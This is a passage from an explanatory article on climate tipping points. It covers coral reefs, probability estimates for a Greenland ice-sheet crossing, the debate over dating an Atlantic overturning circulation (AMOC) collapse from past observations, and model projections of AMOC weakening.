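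In October 2025 the University of Exeter report announced that warm-water reefs were crossing their tipping point, with the world about 1.4 °C warmer than in 1850–1900. The university's press release said reefs were "passing" the threshold. The Guardian's *Planet’s 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached* reported that the Earth had reached its first catastrophic tipping point, and Science Media Centre Spain used a stronger headline, *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025). McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), the scientists responsible for the coral chapter, were more careful. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, they wrote, "We’re not saying everything is now lost", and described a process that differs from reef to reef.

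They give three reasons for the claim:

- Warming of about 1.35 °C is above the central estimate of 1.2 °C.
- The year 2024 was hotter than the upper estimate of 1.5 °C.
- Long-term warming will reach 1.5 °C within a decade.

McField and colleagues acknowledge that the first reason was already true in 2023, when the previous edition of the report made no such claim, but they say they have since become more certain that warming will pass 1.5 °C. The second reason relies on comparing a single year with a threshold meant for a long-term average. This matters less for corals than it would for ice, because one hot season can kill corals.

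The strongest evidence comes from observations of reefs. By April 2025, the global bleaching event that began in 2023 had exposed 83.7% of the world's warm-water corals to enough heat to cause bleaching, compared with 65.7% in 2014–17. In 2024 it reached the southern Great Barrier Reef, which earlier events had largely spared, and killed corals that biologists had thought resilient. Many exposed corals survive, however, and worldwide death figures for the event were not ready when the report appeared. The closest available figure is an estimate that about 14% of the world's coral disappeared between 2009 and 2018, a period that included two earlier global bleaching events.

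Some of the disagreement is about what the term "tipping point" means. Pep Canadell, who directs the Global Carbon Project, mentioned a "controversy over what is and is not a tipping point" in a comment to Science Media Centre Spain. Reefs are hard to classify because each has its own threshold and no physical process links a reef in Belize to one in Indonesia. They decline together because they are all exposed to the same warming. For that reason, the 2022 synthesis listed them among the regional systems.

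The number is also open to dispute. In a 2024 review of coral projections, Klein and colleagues found that most studies give no probabilities, and that the methods predicting the most damage, usually simple models based on accumulated heat, are cited disproportionately often. Laboratory work by Jury and Toonen suggests that many Indo-Pacific corals have enough heritable variation to adapt to warming roughly within the Paris limits, but not to much more. According to the University of Exeter report, however, nobody has confirmed this on real reefs, which also suffer from pollution and overfishing, and corals spread to cooler water too slowly to offset the losses.

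Many reefs seem to be collapsing at today's warming, and more seem likely to follow. The case for 1.2 °C as a threshold for all reefs is weaker. The report's statement that reefs are virtually certain to tip if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C is also weaker, because it relies on treating the top of an estimated range as a hard limit. An older IPCC projection, which Armstrong McKay and colleagues cited in 2022, is more useful for planning. It projects a loss of 70–90% of reefs at 1.5 °C and nearly all at 2 °C.

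### From a threshold to a year

If both the threshold and future warming were known exactly, finding the crossing date would mean reading a year off a graph. Since neither is, the best a forecaster can do is a probability. For each possible threshold, take the chance that warming by year T exceeds it, then average those chances, giving more weight to the more plausible thresholds:

P(crossed by T) = ∫ P(warming by T > θ) p(θ) dθ

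Here θ is the threshold and p(θ) is its probability density. A calculation for Greenland needs five assumptions:

1. Greenland has a threshold. There is a 5% chance that it lies below 0.8 °C, a 50% chance that it lies below 1.5 °C and a 95% chance that it lies below 3.4 °C.
2. Between those points the probabilities follow a bell curve in the logarithm of temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.38 below 1.5 °C and 0.50 above it.
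3. Emissions follow SSP2-4.5, so warming around 2050 is 2.0 °C, with the 5–95% range of 1.6–2.5 °C given earlier. For 2081–2100 the IPCC's best estimate is 2.7 °C (2.1–3.5 °C), which is slightly low as a stand-in for the year 2100.
4. The threshold and the amount of warming are independent.
5. The ice sheet tips as soon as warming passes the threshold.

Suppose warming in 2050 is exactly 2.0 °C. The logarithm of 2.0/1.5 is 0.29, which is 0.58 standard deviations above the middle of the curve. 72% of a bell curve lies below that point, so there is a 72% chance that the threshold is lower than 2.0 °C. The last column is the average of this chance over every possible amount of warming in 2050.

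| Year | If warming is low | If warming is central | If warming is high | Average over all warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 55% (1.6 °C) | 72% (2.0 °C) | 85% (2.5 °C) | 71% |
| 2100 | 75% (2.1 °C) | 88% (2.7 °C) | 96% (3.5 °C) | 87% |

The same method gives a 43% chance that today's warming of 1.4 °C has already passed Greenland's threshold. Further warming between now and 2050 therefore accounts for only 28 percentage points of the 71%.

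These figures are less certain than they look because they depend on which warming threshold is right. If it is 1.6 °C, as in one ice-sheet model, the chance of crossing it by 2050 is 95%. If it is 2.7 °C, as in another, the chance is about 1% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. A 2024 study by Petrini and colleagues found that nearly all the ice melts at 3.2–3.4 °C. A threshold of 3.3 °C gives almost no chance of a crossing by 2050 and about a 10% chance by 2100.

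Uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, matters much less. It accounts for most of the spread in warming under a given scenario, but across that spread the 2100 figure ranges only from 75% to 96%. The first assumption also excludes the possibility that no threshold exists at any level of warming we could reach. Giving that possibility a 10% chance would lower the two averages to 64% and 78%.

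For the other systems, the evidence supports little more than a rough timetable. On the same path, warming passes 1.5 °C around 2030, 2.0 °C around 2050 and 2.3 °C around 2070.

| System | Low end of range reached | Central estimate reached | High end of range reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs | Already | Already | About 2030 |
| Greenland | Already | About 2030 | After 2100 |
| West Antarctica | Already | About 2030 | After 2100 |
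| Permafrost, abrupt thaw | Already | About 2030 | About 2070 |
| Amazon | About 2030 | After 2100 | After 2100 |

Around 2030 is therefore a defensible central date for both ice sheets, but plausible dates range from the late twentieth century to after 2100, and naming a decade without that range would be misleading.

### Why a slow system can survive an overshoot

The fifth assumption is the most likely to make the sum too high. Just beyond a threshold, the feedback is only slightly stronger than the processes that stabilize the system, so the system changes slowly. If warming falls back below the threshold soon enough, the system returns to its old state.

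In 2019, Ritchie and colleagues worked out the trade-off between how far and how long a system can exceed its threshold without tipping. The peak excess multiplied by the square of the time above the threshold must stay below a constant, which is larger for slower systems. Doubling the time therefore means cutting the peak excess to a quarter to keep the same risk of tipping. In the one-line model from the start, where a pressure f tips the system at 0.385, the constant is about 2.3 if the pressure rises and falls smoothly. That system can withstand a peak excess of 0.1 for nearly 5 units of time without tipping, or 0.025 for nearly 10.

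Greenland's past provides some evidence that the length of a warm period affects how much ice is lost. The ice sheet lost only part of its mass in the warm period that began 130,000 years ago, but may have collapsed in the one about 400,000 years ago. The one 400,000 years ago may have been slightly warmer, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues attribute the larger loss mainly to that period's greater length.

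The University of Exeter report applies Ritchie's rule to future warming. If the world stabilises at 2 °C, five tipping systems are as likely as not to tip. If it peaks at 2 °C but returns to 1.5 °C within 100 years, the number falls to three. If warming stays at 3 °C, eight systems are likely to tip, but the same return to 1.5 °C would halve that number. The return would not help reefs, because they respond within a few years.

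For Greenland, the benefit depends on the final temperature. UNEP's lowest remaining pathway peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C, and the sum above gives a 60–64% chance that this peak exceeds the threshold. If the ice responds so slowly that only the final temperature matters, the chance falls to 50% for a return to 1.5 °C and to about 14% for a return to 1.0 °C. These odds support the report's recommendation to stabilise below 1 °C in the long run. Getting there would require removing an enormous amount of carbon dioxide from the air, and even more if any system had tipped and released carbon in the meantime.

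Under current policies, temperatures are still rising in 2100, so any overshoot of Greenland's threshold would not end this century. The ice sheet's slow response would only delay the point after which cooling could no longer save it. The 87% figure is the chance that warming will have passed the threshold by 2100. The chance that the loss will be unstoppable by then is lower, but nobody can yet say by how much. In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues guessed that the ice sheets could tolerate an overshoot lasting decades, and called for more research on the limit.

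### What the 62% figure measures

Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025), in *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies*, did the same kind of calculation for all sixteen systems on the 2022 list. They used FaIR, a climate model simple enough that they could run it 5,000 times for each of five emissions scenarios. Each run went to the year 2500, and they varied how strongly the climate responds to emissions. For each run, they also drew a random threshold for every system from curves fitted to the 2022 ranges. A system's probability of tipping is the share of runs in which warming exceeds its threshold.

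The researchers did not know how much overshoot each system can withstand, so they applied two rules. Under the strict rule, a system tips as soon as warming passes its threshold. Under the lenient rule, it tips only if average warming between 2400 and 2500 is above the threshold. If we ignore links between systems, the true probability should lie between the two results. The researchers then repeated the strict version with extra carbon from the Amazon and permafrost.

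| Emissions scenario | Lenient rule | Strict rule | Strict rule with extra carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 (very low) | 11% | 26% | 27% |
| SSP1-2.6 (low) | 26% | 37% | 39% |
| SSP2-4.5 (intermediate) | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| SSP3-7.0 (high) | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| SSP5-8.5 (very high) | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The headline figure of 62% is the lenient result for SSP2-4.5, the scenario closest to current policies. It is the average probability of tipping across the sixteen systems, so about ten of them would be expected to tip. The chance that at least one tips is much higher, at least 96%, because West Antarctica alone has a 96% chance in the same calculation. The lenient rule uses only temperatures in the 25th century, so the 62% is not the chance of tipping by 2050 or 2100.

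The figures for individual systems also vary widely around the average: 93% for Greenland, 44% for the Amazon and below 10% for the main East Antarctic ice sheet. Greenland's figure is higher than the 87% calculated above for 2100, partly because most runs keep warming after 2100 and partly because Deutloff and colleagues used the older upper limit of 3.0 °C.

Several of their choices raise their estimates. The curve they fitted for West Antarctica reaches its 95% point at 2.3 °C instead of the intended 3 °C. Their version of FaIR also allows very high climate sensitivities, with a 95th percentile of about 6.6 °C compared with the IPCC's 5 °C, although they expect this to have little effect on the probabilities. A larger problem is that every threshold comes from the 2022 synthesis. The 62% is a useful way to express that group's judgement as a probability, but not an independent check on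 it. Averages inferred from a 2009 survey of experts gave probabilities of only 52% for Greenland and 34% for West Antarctica by 2200 under similar warming. Deutloff and colleagues attribute most of the gap to newer research that has lowered the thresholds.

The difference between scenarios is more robust than any single figure because it depends little on how the curves were drawn. The average is 62–64% in the intermediate scenario and 26–37% in the low one. The two rules differ most in the low scenarios, where temperatures peak and then fall, so how well slow systems tolerate a temporary peak matters most in the futures that governments say they are aiming for.

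### When one system pushes another

The estimates so far treat each system separately, but the systems can affect each other, for example by releasing carbon. This effect looks modest. In the intermediate scenario, Deutloff and colleagues find that carbon from the Amazon and from abrupt changes in permafrost adds a median of 0.13 °C of warming by 2100 (5–95% range 0.01 to 0.59 °C). That warming raises the average chance of tipping by three percentage points and sets off no chain of further tipping. They left out gradual permafrost thaw, which has no threshold but would add more carbon.

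Physical links between systems could matter more, but their model does not include them. In 2025 Armstrong McKay and colleagues assessed twenty such links. Fifteen make the system they act on less stable, four make it more stable and one is unclear. Nine of the twenty involve the AMOC. The tally is a poor measure of overall risk because it counts weak and strong links equally. The researchers think that links between systems add to the danger but take time to act, and that the size and speed of warming matter more.

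Some links work against each other. Meltwater from Greenland weakens the AMOC, but a weaker AMOC carries less heat north, which cools Greenland and slows the melting. A weaker AMOC would probably also bring more rain to the southern Amazon and less to the north, although drying from global warming appears to outweigh the extra rain in the south. Adding such links to the Greenland calculation could raise or lower the 2050 figure.

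## Can the date of tipping be read from past observations?

The estimates so far depend on a threshold from a model or the geological past. Some researchers try to do without one by looking in observations for signs that a system is losing stability, then extending the trend to the year when none would be left. This method produced one widely reported date for a collapse of the AMOC, around the middle of this century.

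### Why systems slow down before they tip

A stable system recovers from small disturbances. If a harsh winter pushes it away from its usual state, the gap shrinks at a rate λ per year, so a fraction exp(−λ) of the gap remains after one year. Close to a threshold, the feedbacks that restore the system barely outweigh those that push it further away, so λ falls towards zero. Researchers call this critical slowing down. In the one-line model introduced earlier, λ is 2 when the pressure f is zero, about 0.86 when f is 0.3, and zero at the threshold of 0.385.

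Nobody can push the Atlantic and time its recovery, but the weather pushes it constantly. If those pushes are random and keep the same strength σ, slower recovery has two measurable effects:

- The variance, σ²/(2λ), rises because new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded.
- The correlation between one year and the next, exp(−λ), rises because more of last year's disturbance is left.

The simplest model of this kind of tipping is dx/dt = d − x², where d is the distance between the pressure and its threshold. The stable state is √d and the recovery rate, λ, is 2√d, so λ² = 4d. If the pressure rises steadily, λ² falls in a straight line, and extending that line to zero gives the crossing date. Other models follow this rule only near the threshold. In the one-line model, for example, a line through λ² at f = 0 and f = 0.3 reaches zero at about f = 0.367, slightly before the true threshold.

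Suppose the year-to-year correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.80 over 50 years. Then λ falls from 0.51 to 0.22, and λ² falls from 0.261 to 0.050, or about 0.0042 a year. At that pace, λ² reaches zero about 12 years later. If the final correlation is really 0.75, λ² reaches zero after about 23 years instead.

| Final correlation | λ | λ² | Years until λ² reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 6 |
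| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.050 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.083 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.127 | 48 |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.186 | 123 |

With 50 yearly values, the standard error of a correlation near 0.8 is about 0.085, so an error of 0.05 is ordinary and every row of the table is within two standard errors of 0.80. Monthly measurements barely help, because neighbouring months give nearly the same information. The relative error in λ is roughly √(2/(λT)), where T is the length of the record in years. With 50 years of data, that is 42% for λ = 0.22 but 11% for a system that recovers within a few months.

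### A date for the Atlantic circulation

Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, and that record is far too short for this method. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, therefore used sea-surface temperature as a stand-in. They took monthly temperatures for 1870 to 2020 from HadISST, a reconstruction by Britain's Hadley Centre, and averaged them over the subpolar gyre, a system of rotating currents south of Greenland. A weaker AMOC should bring less heat there. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the rise in the global average sea-surface temperature.

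Both variance and correlation in this index rose above their natural range around 1970. To turn that into a date, the Ditlevsens made four main assumptions:

1. The AMOC behaves like the simplest tipping model.
2. It was in balance until 1924, and since then the pressure on it has risen in a straight line and will continue to do so.
3. The weather's random pushes have no memory from one moment to the next.
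4. The temperature index follows the strength of the AMOC.

Extending the straight line gave a tipping date of 2057. The Ditlevsens prefer a second calculation, which finds the version of the model that makes the whole temperature record most probable. It gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. They calculated the interval by simulating 1,000 records from the fitted model and estimating a date from each, so it reflects chance variation in the record but not the possibility that the model is wrong. They acknowledge that this possibility makes the true uncertainty larger, and that the collapse might be only partial.

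The Ditlevsens' preprint of April 2023 gave an interval of 2034 to 2128 for the date of tipping, and the article published that July gave 2025 to 2095. In *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025), they fixed a coding error that had made the central date eight years too early. The date changes much more if they subtract global warming from the index once, as earlier researchers did, instead of twice. It then moves to 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288. The Ditlevsens defend subtracting it twice, arguing that the far north warms faster than the world as a whole and that subtracting twice gives the best match with ship-based measurements of the AMOC.

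### What happens when the assumptions change

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that nobody can date a collapse this way. Their first objection concerns the model. They generated 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip, adding a downward trend and random pushes that became more strongly correlated with earlier ones over time. The Ditlevsens' method gave a tipping date for every record, and extending the correlation trend gave one for about three-quarters.

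The assumption about future pressure is also doubtful. The Ditlevsens note that the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, which determines its warming effect, has risen almost in a straight line. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that this would continue only under SSP5-8.5, the very high emissions scenario. The fitted recovery rate, about 3.1 per year, is another problem. At that rate, most of a disturbance to the simulated AMOC fades in about four months. In climate models, the AMOC varies most over periods of 5 to 100 years. Such fast recovery makes λ look easy to measure. If the real circulation recovers over years or decades, 150 years of data contain much less information than the Ditlevsens' interval implies.

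The second objection is that one temperature index may not represent the AMOC. Winds and clouds also affect temperatures in the gyre, and the gyre may have a tipping point of its own. The third is that ships took few measurements in the 19th century, and the method used to fill the gaps in HadISST pulls poorly observed areas towards the average. That suppresses early variability, so variance rises as coverage improves, even if the ocean has not changed. Among the temperature datasets that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only HadISST shows variance rising over the whole period.

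They then repeated the Ditlevsens' calculation with three indices and three temperature datasets. According to slides by Ben-Yami and colleagues, the dates ranged from 2050 to 4780, and as late as 8065 when they included 200 equally plausible versions of one dataset. In some cases, nearly a quarter of those versions gave no tipping date. Dates from a poor index would not discredit the 2065 estimate, but researchers do not agree on which index is best. Even with the Ditlevsens' own index, switching datasets moves the date from this century to after the year 3000.

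Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, replaced the Ditlevsens' equation, which always contains a tipping point, with a slightly more flexible equation that may or may not contain one. The new equation fits the temperature record at least as well, and standard statistical comparisons favour it even after penalising its extra flexibility. Its best fit shows the AMOC weakening smoothly without tipping. When Morr and colleagues generated artificial records from this smooth version and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them, the estimated tipping dates still clustered around the middle of this century.

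They also checked the confidence interval. A 95% interval should contain the true date in at least 95% of trials, whatever that date is. In simulations with a true date of 2174, about 15% of the intervals ended by 2109 and so missed it. Part of the error comes from a penalty in the fitting procedure that steers one parameter away from small values. Removing the penalty hardly changes the start of the interval but moves the end by centuries or millennia.

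| Version of the estimate | Central date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, as corrected | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| The same, subtracting global warming once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Morr and colleagues, no penalty, original code | Not given | 2042–2834 |
| Morr and colleagues, no penalty, improved code | Not given | 2042–5108 |
| Morr and colleagues, Bayesian version | 2122 | 2055–2512 |

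All of these ranges assume that the AMOC will tip, so none gives the probability that it will. The two critiques share several authors and should not count as independent confirmation of each other. But anyone can check the main result, that the method finds a tipping date even in data from a system that is not approaching a tipping point, and this seems to invalidate the 2065 estimate. The Ditlevsens do not appear to have published a reply. Their correction did not change the assumptions, and they still predict "with high confidence" in the corrected article that tipping will happen as soon as mid-century.

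In that article, they suggested testing the method on climate-model simulations. The collapse simulated by van Westen and colleagues is a suitable test because its true date is known. Ben-Yami and colleagues report that the method did not give an accurate date for most 150-year stretches of that simulation, because the result depended heavily on which decades were included.

This means that the temperature record provides very little evidence that a collapse would come by mid-century rather than much later or not at all, though a collapse by mid-century isn't ruled out.

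### Detecting lost stability without dating a collapse

The critics still see some value in early warning signals. Niklas Boers, who co-wrote both critiques, reported signs of lost stability in the AMOC in 2021. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain in 2023, he objected to naming a year or even a decade for tipping. Detecting lost stability requires only evidence that λ has fallen, while dating the tipping also requires the size of the fall, the shape of the curve and the future pressure. Errors that barely affect detection can therefore move the date by centuries. Ben-Yami and colleagues cite their own 2023 analysis, in which they found a significant fall in the recovery rate even after allowing for uncertainty in the data. They advise caution with variance, the signal that the Ditlevsens considered more reliable.

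Other evidence on stability is mixed. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds a loss of stability in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic recorded in bivalves* (2025) uses the shells of clams and similar animals, which avoids the gaps in ship measurements. The early 20th century destabilization did not end in an AMOC collapse, so a loss of stability can evidently stop or reverse.

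By contrast, Reschenhofer (2024) found no warning signs using annual data and different statistical methods, in *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication of an imminent collapse*. Morr and colleagues found that the Ditlevsens had not weighted their temperature grid correctly by area and had included cells covered by sea ice. With both errors corrected, the index no longer passes the Ditlevsens' own test for a significant rise in variance and correlation. *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship* (2026) adds that temperatures could become more variable simply because the atmosphere has more influence on them than before.

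Slower recovery also does not always precede tipping, because a system can become less stable and settle at a new level without any threshold ahead. The subpolar North Atlantic has probably lost some stability, but this is weaker evidence of an approaching AMOC collapse than the phrase "early warning signal" implies.

### Tipping without a warning

A chance disturbance can tip a system while λ is still well above zero. In the simplest model, the average wait is (π/√d) exp(8d^1.5/(3σ²)) years, where d is the distance to the threshold. With σ² = 0.3, close to the Ditlevsens' estimate, the wait is about 2,000 years at d = 0.8 but only about 47 years at d = 0.4. Halving the distance from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore makes a chance collapse about 40 times more likely in any given year, and earlier data may show no sign of the disturbance that causes it.

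This leaves a limited period in which a warning is useful. In the Ditlevsens' model, a 50-year window of data can reliably show higher variance only from about 60 years before the crossing date. From about 20 years before that date, the average wait for a chance collapse is less than 50 years. Their date of 2065 is when the stable state would disappear, so by their own account the collapse could come earlier.

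Fast forcing causes a different problem, because critical slowing down measures the stability of a state only while the system stays close to it. If the forcing changes too quickly, the system falls behind and can tip even though a stable state still exists, so λ need not approach zero first. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) produced this behaviour in a climate model. The AMOC remained stable up to 5.5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at about 2 °C under faster increases. Trends observed under slow forcing may therefore be of little use for predicting tipping under faster forcing.

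Tipping can also happen in stages. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) concerns cases in which parts of the circulation fail one after another, which makes it hard to tell from a warning signal whether a partial or full collapse is coming, or when.

### Newer methods and the tests they have passed

Some researchers look for physical signs instead of statistical ones. In their simulated collapse, van Westen and colleagues found that the AMOC's transport of fresh water across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum before tipping. Data that combine observations with a model suggest that the real AMOC is moving towards that minimum. In the detailed ocean model used in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades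 before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward drift since 1993, but no such jump. Both signs have the advantage of a known mechanism, but each comes from one simulated collapse and might not appear in a different model.

Machine learning can use more of the data than a single index captures. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) uses reservoir computing, in which a fixed network with random connections processes the data and only its output layer learns to predict what comes next. The paper then estimates the system's stability from the trained network. It compares the method with variance, correlation and deep learning, and applies it to Atlantic temperature and salinity. The method showed the AMOC approaching a threshold, in line with earlier studies. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the method also extrapolates from a short observational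 record, and nobody knows the right answer for the real AMOC.

Simulated collapses provide a better test. *Data-driven sequential analysis of tipping in high-dimensional complex systems* (2026) applies its method to van Westen's simulation, using nearly 19,000 values to describe the AMOC at each time step. The researchers checked whether the signals held up when they prepared the data differently or left out surface temperatures. But observations of the real circulation are far less detailed. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) tried to date the collapse from more realistic data. Its method worked on a simulated collapse only when it used data from late in the run, and it failed at some locations.

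No method has passed the most important test, predicting a real AMOC collapse, because nobody has directly observed one. The observational record is also short, which better algorithms cannot change. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, obtained up to 250 years of warning in a simulation, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Even a decline takes decades to confirm. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations and their predictability*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate that the direct measurements begun in 2004 must run for at least 29 to 67 years to detect one, which means until at least 2033 to 2071.

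Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, is trying to improve both the observations and the methods. The 25 teams in its £114 million *Forecasting Tipping Points* programme are designing cheaper sensors, deploying instruments on the Greenland ice sheet and in the subpolar gyre, and building new models. In August 2026, ARIA described an early demonstration system for the gyre, which it wants to develop with the people who would use the warnings. It has invited applications by 2 December 2026 from co-funders and others who could help sustain the system. In an article for WWF, the agency warned that an early warning system for tipping points "may not even be possible".

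## How likely is a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, and when?

Past temperatures cannot date a collapse of the AMOC, so most estimates of its future come from simulations of the coming centuries. Earlier IPCC reports called an abrupt collapse before 2100 very unlikely (a probability below 10%) because no projection contained one. In AR6 (2021), the IPCC replaced that estimate with only medium confidence that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) attributes the change to the model errors described earlier, such as the omission of Greenland's meltwater.

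The IPCC uses "abrupt" to mean within about three decades. A slow shutdown from 2060 to 2140 would therefore be consistent with its judgement, and much of the argument since 2021 has been about that possibility.

The IPCC was more confident that the AMOC will weaken. AR6 projected a decline by 2100 of 24% with low emissions (range 4–46%) and 39% with very high emissions (17–55%), according to Keating's *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?* The IPCC had low confidence in the exact numbers.

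### Weaker by 2100, possibly gone by 2300

*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) is the most reassuring of the later studies. It analysed runs of 34 CMIP6 models in which carbon dioxide in the air suddenly quadruples and stays at that level for 150 years. After 90 years the AMOC was 20–81% weaker, with an average of 54%. The study also examined runs of seven of the models with 0.3 Sv of extra fresh water in the North Atlantic, in which the AMOC weakened by 61% on average. The circulation did not stop in any of the runs.

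Baker and colleagues attribute this to the winds around Antarctica, which pull deep water up to the surface. An equal amount of water has to sink elsewhere, and at present it sinks mainly in the North Atlantic. The AMOC could stop only if water sank in the Pacific or Indian Ocean instead. When carbon dioxide was quadrupled, such a circulation appeared in 91% of the models, but it averaged only 4.9 Sv, too weak to replace the AMOC. The researchers conclude that a collapse this century is unlikely, but add that the risk would be higher if models underestimate this second circulation.

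Drijfhout and colleagues studied what happens to the AMOC after 2100, when most simulations end, using 20 scenario runs from ten models that modellers had continued to 2300 or 2500. They counted the AMOC as shut down if its flow fell below 6 Sv at the depth where it used to be strongest and net northward flow below the surface layer was less than 2.5 Sv. Under very high emissions (SSP5-8.5), the AMOC shut down in all nine models with extended runs. Under low emissions (SSP1-2.6), it shut down in two of nine. Only two models had extended runs for the intermediate scenario, SSP2-4.5. In one of them, the AMOC shut down in 2 of 14 runs that differed only in their starting conditions. In the other, it shut down in none of five.

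The study's best-known figures come from a rule of thumb. Whenever the flow in an extended run was below about 10 Sv in 2100, the circulation later shut down. Drijfhout and colleagues applied this rule to the models whose runs end in 2100. Under very high emissions, 57% of those models fell below the threshold, and including the nine extended models brings the share to 70% of all models. The shares are 37% for intermediate emissions and 25% for low emissions. Some reports give lower numbers because of an error in the paper's closing paragraph, which Drijfhout (2025) corrected a month later in *Corrigendum*.

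The 37% estimate for intermediate emissions matters most because that scenario is closest to current policies, but the estimate also has the least support. The two intermediate runs that shut down did not fall below 10 Sv until the middle of the 22nd century, so the 10 Sv rule seems untested for intermediate emissions. The rule could also miss some shutdowns, since three extended models were still above 10 Sv in 2100 and later shut down.

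In these simulations, the AMOC's decline starts with a weakening of deep mixing. Each winter, cold air chills the surface of the seas around southern Greenland and Norway until the water is dense enough to mix downwards. Warmer air takes less heat out of the water, so the mixing weakens and fresh water from rain collects at the surface. The AMOC then slows, and the salt-advection feedback weakens the mixing further. Mixing declines about 30 years before the AMOC does, and in many models the mixing stops around the middle of this century. Measurements show shallower mixing over the last five to ten years, but that could be natural variability.

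van Westen and colleagues used a related sign in a second 2025 study. They looked for the point at which the surface of the northern Atlantic starts to gain buoyancy overall instead of losing it. Keating reports that this gave an onset of collapse as early as 2063 under intermediate emissions and a threshold of about 2.5 °C, well below the 4 °C in the 2022 synthesis by Armstrong McKay and colleagues. On the warming path used earlier for Greenland, the world reaches 2.5 °C only around 2080. The sign is also not equally clear in every model. In the British model UKESM, Drijfhout and colleagues found no clear change from loss to gain when they averaged over all the mixing regions, although the AMOC there shuts down under very high emissions.

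### Using measurements to choose between models

Models disagree so much that their average is of little use. Under SSP2-4.5 they project a weakening of 32 ± 37% by 2100, a range from a slight strengthening to the loss of more than two-thirds of the flow. Two groups tried to narrow this range with observations and got quite different answers.

Both used a method called an emergent constraint. The researcher finds something measurable today that correlates with the size of the future decline across models, fits a line through the models, and reads off the decline at the measured value. Suppose three models have a flow today of 14, 18 and 22 Sv and lose 20%, 30% and 40% of it. The real flow is about 17 Sv, so the line gives a loss of 27.5%. Now suppose all three have the wrong salinity in the South Atlantic, and models with the right salinity lose 20 percentage points more. Correcting this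 error too raises the estimate to 47.5%, so the result depends on which errors the researcher corrects.

Bonan and colleagues (2025) used direct measurements of the flow and a physical relation between seawater density and the depth of the circulation to estimate that the AMOC would weaken by 18–43% (3–6 Sv) by 2100, even with very high emissions. Models that simulate too strong a circulation today tend to project greater weakening, so correcting for this lowers the estimate. In the large set of simulations analysed in *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship*, for example, the flow falls from about 24 Sv to less than 10 Sv by the end of the century, but the real AMOC has not been as strong as 24 Sv in any year since measurements began.

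Portmann and colleagues (2026) used more observations, including sea-surface temperature and salinity in several regions. With many related measurements and only a few dozen models, an ordinary regression tends to fit coincidences. They therefore tried several methods and preferred ridge regression, which Portmann told Science News, in *The outlook for a climate-regulating ocean current is…not good*, is well known in statistics but rare in climate science. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

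Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + α Σβⱼ²

where yᵢ is the future weakening in model i, xᵢ is the set of present-day values in that model, and α sets the penalty on large coefficients. To compare methods, the team left out one model at a time and predicted its decline from the others. Ridge regression had the smallest error, and it gave a weakening of 51 ± 8% under SSP2-4.5. The stronger decline reflects the salinity correction mentioned earlier, which ICCI traces to surface water in the South Atlantic. Under low emissions, the estimate was only 19.5 ± 25.4%.

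The two ranges meet only at 43%, so at least one of them is probably too narrow. Portmann's method can predict the results of a left-out model, but that test cannot reveal an error that all the models share, such as missing meltwater. The ±8 margin is therefore too small for the real Atlantic. Bonan has called for work with higher-resolution models that include more sophisticated processes, according to Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change*.

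Whether the AMOC's projected strength in 2100 points to a later collapse depends largely on which of the two statistical corrections one trusts. Applied to the measured average of 16.9 Sv, Bonan's range leaves 9.6–13.9 Sv in 2100 and Portmann's leaves 6.9–9.6 Sv. Neither range meets the 6 Sv standard for collapse, but all of Portmann's is below the 10 Sv threshold in Drijfhout's rule, while nearly all of Bonan's is above it.

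### What the ocean itself shows so far

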